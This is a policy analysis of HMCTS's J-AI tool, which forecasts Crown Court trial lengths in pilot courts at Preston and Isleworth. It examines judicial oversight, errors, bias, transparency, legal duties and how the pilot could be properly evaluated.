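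The barristers also complained of "added red tape" for people who are already overworked. The extra work now includes a hearing before a judge for each trial that the court did not reach. If overlisting caused the same share of ineffective trials in April to June 2026 as in late 2025, that would mean about 500 hearings a quarter, though many courts presumably held them already. Yip says the aim is to have the right information available when courts need it, not to create bureaucracy. That may be true, but lawyers still have to supply the information. A retired defence lawyer, commenting on Rozenberg's article, recalled decades of form-filling that left advocates exhausted before they stood up in court.

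Pump Court mainly objected that the rules create no extra courtrooms, judges or advocates. The Lady Chief Justice largely agrees about the need for resources, writing in her foreword to the July response that reforms need sufficient long-term funding to reduce the backlog. Changing the order of a queue does not shorten it, and each case that moves forward makes others wait longer. The framework could still help courts complete more cases if the meetings three weeks before trial catch problems in time for another trial to use the slot. Even if the backlog stayed the same size, the new order would be worth having if the people most harmed by delay waited less.

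## Who decides, and how errors are to be caught

Judges wrote the new listing rules, but HMCTS, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, is developing the software that will advise the people who apply them. This raises a constitutional question because the government has an interest in many of the cases. The state brings most Crown Court prosecutions, mainly through the Crown Prosecution Service. The service decides independently whom to prosecute, but the Attorney General, a government minister, supervises it. Some prosecutions are for offences against the state itself, such as breaches of the Official Secrets Acts.

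The government could influence the order of cases without a minister taking an interest in any particular trial. The Ministry of Justice also runs the prisons, and software that favoured custody cases would sooner free some of the places taken up by defendants awaiting trial. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's Practice Direction, custody does not by itself determine a case's priority, so developers who gave it extra weight would be overriding that rule, even if the policy were sensible. The listing officer might notice only slightly different suggested dates. J-AI, as HMCTS described it in March, forecasts how long trials will take and doesn't rank them, so this danger would arise mainly if HMCTS extended it.

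The Lady Chief Justice's authority over listing comes from statute as well as the Concordat. In July the Judiciary of England and Wales cited section 7 of the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, which makes her responsible for arrangements to deploy judges and allocate work within the courts. Sackman, like Lammy, accepts that listing is a matter for the judges, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK’s new judicial national listing framework to utilize artificial intelligence*. The judges also have some say in what HMCTS builds, because the Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice run the agency in partnership.

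### From a forecast to a trial date

Suppose the lawyers in the dangerous driving case estimate three days, and the judge agrees. Before looking for a date, the listing officer checks J-AI, which forecasts five. The court has a three-day gap in June, but its first five-day gap is in November. To avoid an overrun, the officer offers the judge two dates in November, and the judge picks one.

The judge made the decision, as the rules require, but never learned that June was possible. A judge who knew this might have accepted the risk of an overrun, especially if one of the passers-by was already forgetting details.

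The Practice Direction documents the human steps in this process but not the first one.

| Step | Who acts | What the Practice Direction says |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the trial's length | J-AI | Nothing about AI |
| Look for possible dates | Listing officer | Staff work under the Resident Judge's direction |
| Set the tier and review the time estimate | A judge | The judge sets the tier and the court reviews the estimate at each pre-trial hearing |
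| Oversee listing at the court | Resident Judge | The court must monitor ineffective trials and deal with systemic causes |

The officer therefore has no instruction there on what to do when a forecast and a confirmed estimate disagree. A simple rule requiring staff to show the judge the forecast, and any earlier date it ruled out, would solve most of the problem. A Resident Judge could put this rule in the Court Listing Plan, which staff must follow when they act on a judge's behalf. The judiciary's July response describes the AI as assisting judges, with listing officers in support, which suggests that judges expect to see the forecasts themselves.

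Some decisions, such as certain agreed changes of date and many transfers between courts, don't go before a judge, so the listing officer may be the only person who checks the forecast. Delegating a listing decision does not "remove or diminish" the judge's responsibility for it, but a Resident Judge can oversee only what someone has recorded.

### Which rules cover the tool

In December 2025 the justice minister Baroness Levitt told Parliament that the judiciary has its own AI policies and that HMCTS has separate principles for the systems it builds (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). J-AI could fall under either or both. In her March answer, Sackman called listing an "operational activity", which points towards HMCTS's principles. But the Practice Direction calls listing a judicial function and uses "operational" only for the staff's part in it, which points towards the judiciary's policies.

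The judiciary's rules on checking are stricter. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, covers tools "used by or on behalf of the judiciary". *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judge responsible must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the Statement also forbids AI from displacing a judge's discretion. Choosing between trial dates is a matter of discretion.

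Whether judges could follow the first rule in listing depends on how courts use the tool. The Crown Court lists about seven trials a week in each of its buildings, and a judge could look at one forecast for each trial. But each building has more than 900 open cases on average, and if the software updated every case's forecast weekly, no judge could review and approve them individually. The judiciary would then have to decide whether a forecast that only a listing officer sees counts as "judicial work".

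The Statement also limits judges to approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have no web access. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead. People can also escalate concerns through the group. The judiciary will keep reviewing its approach as pilots and daily use reveal new risks.

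Courts had been piloting J-AI since at least February, so if the group first examined it under the October Statement, the tool had already been in use for more than seven months. The Statement names pilots including transcription, summarising and building chronologies, but not listing, although "administrative" tasks could conceivably cover it. HMCTS's *Why we're using AI* (2026), a one-page summary from April, also omits listing from the uses it shows. Either list may be incomplete, but the omissions make it harder to tell which body is responsible for vetting the tool.

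The Ministry of Justice also has an AI steering group. Computer Weekly reported that its members include senior leaders from HMCTS and the prison and probation service, and that it oversees AI projects and manages their risks. The ministry promised in its 2025 action plan that AI would support human judgement and protect the independence of decision makers. If the two groups disagreed about J-AI, the judges would have a strong claim to decide whether courts used it, since listing staff work under their direction. A Resident Judge could presumably tell staff to ignore the forecasts. That would be easy during a pilot, but much harder if HMCTS later built the tool so deeply into Common Platform that staff couldn't list a trial without it.

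### What HMCTS has promised about errors

On 27 February 2026, three days after Lammy's speech, the Ministry of Justice received a parliamentary question about how it would prevent AI from causing listing errors. Sackman replied on 9 March that HMCTS was keeping human oversight and accountability during the pilot. She said any work to expand it would include "robust processes" for identifying, challenging and correcting errors. Lessons from Preston and Isleworth, and a later evaluation, would show which safeguards a wider rollout needed, she said.

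Human oversight is the only safeguard that the answer describes as already in place. The others would come with expansion. Designing the full system after learning from a pilot is reasonable, but the two pilot courts hear real trials, and an error could delay those trials by months for defendants and witnesses.

*Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O'Reilly, 2026) sets out HMCTS's nine Responsible AI principles. Four require AI to be lawful, reliable, secure and accountable. The other five relate more directly to listing, and the last column of the table below gives one reading of what each would require.

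| Principle | HMCTS's commitment | What it would require in listing |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | AI will not make decisions that need human oversight | A person chooses the date |
| Fair | AI will not discriminate unfairly | HMCTS checks the errors for each group separately |
| Explainable | People can understand outputs that affect them | Staff can see which facts led to a forecast |
| Transparent | The public can get relevant information about AI in use | HMCTS publishes what J-AI does and how accurate it is |
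| Contestable | People can challenge an output | The parties know when a forecast affected their date |

HMCTS also promises to test, review and monitor every AI tool before and after introducing it, and Family Law reported a similar commitment to "rigorous testing and evaluation" beforehand. By July 2026 the agencies in the Criminal Courts Improvement Group had agreed that AI must assist human decision-making and not replace it, and that strong guardrails, transparency requirements and strict rules on handling data were needed. The judiciary's summary does not include details of these measures.

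Even a well-designed process would struggle to recognise a bad forecast, because a trial that J-AI gives a 20% chance of overrunning may overrun even if the forecast was right. HMCTS would have to look at many trials together. An average Crown Court building starts about 40 trials in three months. If each had a 20% chance of overrunning, the court should expect eight overruns, but anything from three to 13 could easily happen by chance. A true risk of 30% would produce about 12, which is within that range, so staff couldn't tell that the tool was wrong. Over a year and 160 trials, the range would be about 22 to 42, and a true risk of 30% would produce about 48 overruns. Staff could then see the error, provided that somebody had kept the original forecasts.

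### Staff who accept forecasts unchecked

*Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II* (Yates, 2026), published soon after the review, argued that the review's optimism about AI was unjustified. One reason for caution is that people may stop checking a tool that is usually right. In reply, officials mainly point to human oversight, supported by training for judges and court staff.

A review of the decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match at Aston Villa in November 2025 found that the police had justified the ban partly with a fixture invented by Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. Oversight failed, although an officer could have caught the error by checking a list of past matches. Listing officers will have no such record to check when J-AI forecasts that a trial will last five days, because the trial won't have happened yet.

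Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose that 90 of 100 forecasts are good enough and ten are badly wrong. An officer who corrects four of the bad ones, but also overrides 5% of the good ones, removes four errors and adds four or five. Oversight helps only when staff know something that the software doesn't, such as that a particular barrister always underestimates. HMCTS could test whether overrides help by recording each one and comparing the forecast and the officer's estimate with how long the trial took. It would also help if judges formed their own view of an estimate before seeing the tool's forecast.

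### Wrong or missing case data

The new rules give the parties most of the responsibility for correcting the record. They must promptly tell the court about any material change that affects a case's priority or readiness, and they can respond to the Firm List and the Daily List. The government is also spending up to £5 million to give every Crown Court Case Coordinators, who will look for problems in individual cases and resolve them earlier (Ministry of Justice, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson*, 2026). That is roughly £60,000 for each building, probably enough for one or two people.

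These checks should catch many errors in the case file, but J-AI could also misread a correct file. Suppose a judge splits a case with two defendants into separate trials, and three of the six witnesses are needed at each. If J-AI still links all six to both trials, it may forecast two long trials. The lawyers would not notice, because their own papers are correct. If J-AI displayed the main facts behind each forecast ("six witnesses, two defendants"), a listing officer could spot the mistake in seconds.

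### Old habits in the training data

Under HMCTS's reliability principle, AI systems must be "grounded in our own data". Court records are a better basis for forecasting trials than hospital records, but they also reflect each court's past practices, including bad ones.

Two courts might each hear a trial that needs 12 hours in court. One hears cases for four hours a day and finishes in three days. The other manages only three hours a day, because its prisoners often arrive late, and takes four days. A model trained on both courts' records could learn to forecast three days at the first and four at the second. Both forecasts would be accurate, and the second court's trials would no longer overrun their forecasts. But the court would be planning around its late prisoners, and its managers would have one less reason to fix the problem.

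The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that the October 2025 update to the judges' AI guidance covers the risk of bias in training data in more detail, but that advice is general. A remedy for J-AI in particular would be to forecast hearing time in hours and then convert it into days, so that a slow court could see how much time it was losing.

### Longer waits for some groups

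An average accuracy figure can hide large errors for a small group. Suppose that ten in every 100 trials need an interpreter, and that J-AI underestimates their length by a day but is right on average about the others. Its average error across all 100 trials would be only a tenth of a day, but people in the ten trials would face far more overruns and postponements.

Some of the disadvantage would remain even if the forecasts were corrected. If a trial with an interpreter takes five days, an accurate forecast moves it from the three-day gap in June to the five-day gap in November, so the defendant or witness who speaks little English waits five months longer. The same could happen to a disabled witness who needs frequent breaks. Keeping the June date and risking an overrun could also harm people, including those in the next trial. A judge can weigh these harms under the framework, but only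 if the listing officer presents June as an option.

HMCTS's reply to this risk is its fairness principle, but the judges asked for more than a principle when Leveson suggested longer sitting hours for one type of court. They said any such change would need "a proper equality impact assessment" and thorough consultation with the professions. A national listing tool would affect when people come to court at least as much, so it seems to need at least the same assessment and consultation.

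### Dates without reasons

Parties can already object to a date by making representations on the published lists or by applying to a judge to change the date.

The Practice Direction requires a brief written explanation when a Presiding Judge decides who should try a serious case, but it contains no general duty to give reasons for a trial date. The driver's solicitor might therefore learn that the trial is in November without learning that a forecast ruled out June. HMCTS promises a way to contest AI outputs, but a lawyer can't contest a forecast without knowing it exists.

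The simplest solution would be to tell both sides the forecast and the main facts behind it whenever it differs from their estimate. The lawyers could then correct errors, for example by pointing out that two of the witnesses are no longer coming. Some lawyers might learn which facts to exaggerate, though the other side and the judge would have a chance to notice.

### Data protection and equality law

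AI Justice Atlas' *United Kingdom*, part of an Oxford University project, names the Equality Act 2010, the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR among the general laws that may limit the use of AI in courts.

The Equality Act requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased. By the same reasoning, HMCTS should test J-AI itself rather than rely on a developer's assurance. However, the duty doesn't apply to judicial functions or to work that staff do on a judge's behalf. That exception probably covers setting a trial date but not building the software.

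Data protection law generally requires an organisation to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way likely to seriously threaten people's rights. Court records contain details of alleged crimes, health and vulnerability, so a tool that analyses thousands of them would probably need this assessment. The law also gives people extra safeguards against significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. An officer who weighs a forecast against other information is clearly involved, but an officer who accepts 50 suggestions in a morning without opening a file may not be.

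The data protection regulator does not supervise courts acting in a judicial capacity. Judicial independence, which keeps ministers out of listing, also excludes some of the bodies that would normally check a government algorithm. The judges' own steering group and whatever HMCTS publishes are therefore more important.

Under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments are to publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. For J-AI, the most useful details would be the data it uses, its accuracy for different courts and groups, and when a person reviews its output. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) presents its analysis of two Home Office tools as a guide to assessing others. With the same information about J-AI, the driver's solicitor could find out whether it tends to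 overestimate the length of trials with interpreters, and use that finding when asking the judge for a June date.

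## From the first pilots to December 2026

As of early December 2026, about nine months after Lammy's speech, J-AI does not appear to have spread beyond Preston and Isleworth. There has been no public announcement of a national rollout or a date for one. HMCTS does not appear to have published an evaluation or any results from the two courts.

### What ministers and judges said from February to July

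In his speech of 24 February, Lammy described the pilot as still to come, but in his UK Parliament statement he said it had begun. Sackman confirmed at the judges' conference two days later that the pilots were "already underway". Neither minister gave a start date.

In the statement, Lammy said the government supported recommendation 92, on the listing framework, and agreed with recommendation 109, on staff who keep cases moving. On recommendations 94 and 95, which cover AI and scheduling, he said only that the government was "exploring" the idea and piloting tools.

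Sackman was more excited about the tool and called it "game changing", though according to the Law Gazette she also used that phrase for the government's investment on the same occasion. A minister who tries out a forecasting tool can tell whether it runs and is easy to use, but not whether its forecasts are right.

Baroness Carr was more cautious at the same event. She qualified her hopes for predicting trouble with "if successful", and said new tools might identify other priority cases for listing, but only "in the longer term". That second use would involve the software in ranking cases.

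On 9 June the Ministry of Justice said judges were "already planning to use" an AI listing tool, which may have been J-AI. In the same press release it promised to test its planned AI legal assistants in "highly controlled environments" before they reached the Crown Court. Ministers have not described such a stage for J-AI, which went into testing in two working courts. A lighter approach is defensible for a tool that gives a listing officer a number to consider, but it makes the results from those courts more important.

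On 17 July the Judiciary of England and Wales said that judges were working with HMCTS to "explore" the use of AI in listing decisions. It classed this work as "ongoing" and the listing framework as "achieved". Two courts had already been piloting the tool for five months, so "explore" may just be cautious drafting, or it may refer to a wider use of AI than the pilot. Nothing officials said between February and July shows that the tool had moved to a new stage.

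### A new Justice Secretary

On 20 July, three days after the judges' response, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, sacked Lammy, who had announced J-AI. He gave the job to Alex Norris, a former trade union organiser with no legal background. Legal Futures' *Norris takes over as Lord Chancellor as Reeves becomes AG* reports both changes, and the UK government's *Ministerial appointments July 2026* (2026) also lists Norris's appointment. Sackman, the project's most enthusiastic supporter in government, stayed on as courts minister.

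The senior judge most closely involved also changed. Lord Justice Green led the Criminal Courts Improvement Group as Senior Presiding Judge in February, but Lady Justice Yip was Senior Presiding Judge by September.

Norris soon dropped Lammy's plan for more judge-only trials, but the listing tool seems to have survived the change of minister. Sackman said in the Ministry of Justice announcement of 4 October that the government's coming response to Leveson would set out steps to make the courts more efficient, such as "using AI to support the listing of cases". This may be the last time in 2026 that a minister mentioned the idea in public.

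### The government's response to Leveson

The full response, published on 12 October, covered all 180 recommendations from both parts of the review. In its press release, the Ministry of Justice said it accepted "the overwhelming majority" outright or in principle, but did not say how it had answered recommendations 94 and 95.

A rejection would be surprising, given what Sackman had said eight days earlier. But acceptance "in principle" can mean that the government likes an idea but has not funded or scheduled it. Even outright acceptance would not commit the government to J-AI, because Leveson did not name it.

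The press release said the government had set aside £17.4 million for video hearings in which defendants make their first court appearance from a police station, and would pilot them in at least four police force areas. It also gave the funding for Case Coordinators, but did not mention the AI listing tool. Press releases tend to feature whatever is new, so the omission doesn't mean that the ministry had cancelled J-AI. However, the government had still not published a budget or timetable for the tool almost eight months after Lammy announced it.

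### The Law Society's demands

The Law Society wants the government to publish its evaluations of AI in the Crown Court. It also says technology must not replace funding and staff.

Ministers already agree with the second demand in principle, since Lammy conceded in February that efficiency measures alone would not be enough. That does not guarantee funding.

The first demand has not yet been met. Sackman said in March that an evaluation would inform any wider rollout, but no publication date has emerged. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promised on 9 October that AI for judges would be subject to "robust testing", and said its new policy covered pilots and transparency. HMCTS also has a principle of telling the public about the AI it uses. Publishing the evaluation would be the obvious way to keep these promises. It would also let judges at the other Crown Court centres see what the tool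 had done in Preston and Isleworth before they had to use it.

Senior judges have not always asked for equally strong evidence. In July they turned down Leveson's proposal for a pilot of later plea and trial preparation hearings. They had seen no reliable evidence that a delay would produce more guilty pleas, and they feared it would make people wait longer. Leveson also wanted them to extend Liverpool's pre-trial review process to the whole country, "subject to robust evaluation". In reply, they described the Case Progression Meetings that every Crown Court must now hold, but did not mention an evaluation. If they treat J-AI like the first proposal, HMCTS will need reliable figures.

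### What a sound evaluation would measure

The ministry said in June that Justice Transcribe, an AI tool that writes up probation officers' conversations, could free up the equivalent of 18,750 days a year. HMCTS could produce a similar figure for J-AI by counting the hours it saves listing officers and judges. Baroness Carr hopes changes to listing will free up judges' time. But a tool could save staff an hour a day without bringing any trial forward, so an evaluation also needs to measure what happens in court.

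| Measure | What would count as an improvement | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Idle courtroom time | More hours of hearings per sitting day | A court can fill its rooms by overlisting and sending more people home |
| Ineffective trials | A lower rate, with no rise in vacated trials | A court can lower the rate by taking doubtful trials out of the list early |
| Error in time estimates | Forecasts closer to the real length than the lawyers' estimates | Lawyers and judges may pace a trial to fit the time available |
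| Waits by type of case | Shorter waits for some cases, and no longer waits for others | The average falls if a court hears short trials first |

HMCTS would have to publish these figures together, because a court can improve most of them by making another one worse. It should also say in advance which results would count as success. Otherwise, it could check many measures afterwards and announce only one that had improved by luck. If ten unrelated measures each had a 5% chance of showing an improvement through luck, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

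The error in time estimates is the easiest of the four to test. HMCTS could store J-AI's forecasts without showing them to anybody, so that they couldn't influence the trials, and later compare them with how long the trials took. Here is how the comparison might look for four invented trials.

| Trial | Lawyers' estimate | J-AI's forecast | Actual length | Lawyers' error | J-AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
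| A | 3 days | 4 days | 4 days | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 days | 6 days | 5 days | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 days | 3 days | 3 days | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 days | 5 days | 8 days | 4 | 3 |

The lawyers' estimates are wrong by 1.5 days on average, and J-AI's forecasts by one day. But J-AI's forecasts here are the lawyers' estimates plus one day, so a listing officer could have done as well by adding a day to each estimate. A fair test would therefore compare J-AI with the lawyers' estimates, with a simple correction of that kind, and with the listing officer's own guess. It would also give separate results for short and long trials, since trial D accounts for most of the error in both the estimates and the forecasts.

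A silent test can show only whether the forecasts are accurate. Courts have to use them to find out whether they help, and the results may take a long time to arrive. With the typical wait for a jury trial in late 2025, a case that reached the Crown Court on the day of Lammy's speech would come to trial around the start of February 2027. If Preston and Isleworth are using J-AI when they first set trial dates, most of the trials it has influenced had not taken place by December 2026. Those that had would be the quick ones, which are a poor guide to the rest. If the courts mainly use it to check trials a few weeks away, HMCTS could already have useful figures.

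### Choosing comparison courts

Comparing Preston and Isleworth with their own past would not be enough, because something else may have changed in the meantime. The usual solution is to find similar courts without the tool and see how much more the pilot courts improve. Suppose that the ineffective trial rates came out like this:

| Courts | Year before the pilot | Year of the pilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
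| With J-AI | 26% | 21% | Down 5 points |
| Without J-AI | 25% | 22% | Down 3 points |

The courts using J-AI improved by five points and the other courts improved by three, so the best estimate of J-AI's effect is two points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without J-AI. HMCTS could partly test this assumption by checking whether the two groups' rates had risen and fallen together over the previous few years.

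The comparison courts should resemble the pilot courts in size, ineffective trial rate, types of case and share of defendants in custody. Isleworth is in west London and Preston is in Lancashire, so each probably needs its own comparison group. Nearby courts are useful comparisons because they share the same prisons and shortages of barristers, but a pilot is also most likely to affect them. If Preston's trials started to finish when expected, barristers would arrive on time for their next trials elsewhere in the North West. Those courts would improve too, making J-AI look less useful than it was. A mixture of nearby and distant courts would therefore be safer.

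Why the two pilot courts were chosen also matters, and Lammy did not explain this in his statement to MPs. If HMCTS picked well-run courts with keen staff, other courts may struggle to match their results. If it picked courts that had just had a bad year, they would probably have improved anyway, since bad years are partly bad luck.

### Why two courts are too few

Even with good comparison courts, two buildings list too few trials to show a modest effect. At the rate of April to June 2026, two average buildings list about 740 trials a year. With an ineffective rate of 25%, the expected number of ineffective trials is 185, but chance alone could easily produce anything from about 162 to 208.

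Suppose J-AI prevents a quarter of the failures that listing could plausibly influence, which would be a good result. Failures of that kind made up 29% of ineffective trials in 2024, so the overall rate of ineffective trials would fall by less than two percentage points, to about 23%. The two courts would then expect 172 ineffective trials, which is well within the range that chance could produce without J-AI.

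To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, HMCTS would need about 8,700 trials with the tool and the same number without it. That is roughly a year of trials at 24 average buildings in each group. The true number is higher, because trials in the same building tend to fail together.

The accuracy of the forecasts is easier to establish. Each completed trial's length can be compared with both J-AI's forecast and the lawyers' estimate, and about 320 trials a year start in two average court buildings. The pilot could therefore show fairly soon whether J-AI predicts trial lengths better than lawyers do, but probably not whether better predictions get more cases heard.

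### Too many changes in one year

In the year J-AI arrived, the government and the judges were also changing almost everything else about how the Crown Court runs its lists.

| Change | When in 2026 | How it could affect the pilot's results |
|---|---|---|
| No cap on sitting days | From April | More courtrooms open, so courts turn fewer trials away, but trials compete for the same barristers |
| Blitz courts in London | Due from April | Earlier guilty pleas, possibly at Isleworth but not at Preston |
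| New guidance on video links | July | Fewer trials lost because a police officer or expert can't travel |
| National listing rules | October | More checks before trial, and time estimates that include the jury's deliberations |
| Case Coordinators | Announced in February, with funding figures in October | Staff find and fix problems earlier |

Baroness Carr wrote in July that removing the cap allows "greater flexibility and innovation in listing practices". If Isleworth opened another courtroom in May and its ineffective trial rate fell, the extra courtroom would be at least as likely an explanation as J-AI.

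The listing rules complicate even the simplest measure. Suppose a court used to leave deliberation out of its estimates, and a trial estimated at three days took three and a half because the jury deliberated for half a day. Since October, the lawyers should estimate three and a half days for the same trial. Their error disappears, and an evaluation comparing summer with autumn could attribute the improvement to J-AI.

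The government also wants more councils to let prison vans use bus lanes, as they already can in Manchester and Bristol, and it is working with Transport for London to reduce delays in the capital. If the vans start reaching Isleworth on time, its courtrooms will be idle for fewer hours, regardless of J-AI's forecasts.

Comparison courts can allow for a change that affects every court equally, but several of these changes won't. Judges decide whether to hold Blitz courts. Case Coordinators may start in one town months before another, and Lammy said the scheme built on a recent pilot, so some courts may already have had one. HMCTS would need to record when each change started at each court, and leave out comparison courts where the timing was very different.

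The coordinators raise a harder problem because their work overlaps with J-AI's. Lammy described them as specialist staff with delegated judicial powers whose only job is to move cases forward. In the dangerous driving case, J-AI might flag the trial as likely to fail, and a coordinator might then find that nobody had booked the interpreter and arrange the booking. The warning might go unread without a coordinator, but the coordinator might also have found the problem without J-AI by going through the file.

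HMCTS could separate the two effects by comparing courts that have only J-AI, only a coordinator, both or neither. But the government is putting coordinators in every Crown Court, so there will soon be no courts without one. The useful test will then be whether J-AI adds anything in a court where somebody already checks the cases. Results from early 2026 would not show this if Preston and Isleworth had no coordinators then.

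A gradual rollout would give HMCTS a much better test of J-AI than the pilot. HMCTS could divide the Crown Court centres into, say, six groups and draw lots for the order in which they get J-AI, with one group starting every three months. Courts already using it could then be compared with those still waiting. Because the order would be random, the early courts should not be systematically keener or better run than the late ones. The national listing rules could not be tested this way because they took effect in every court on the same day.
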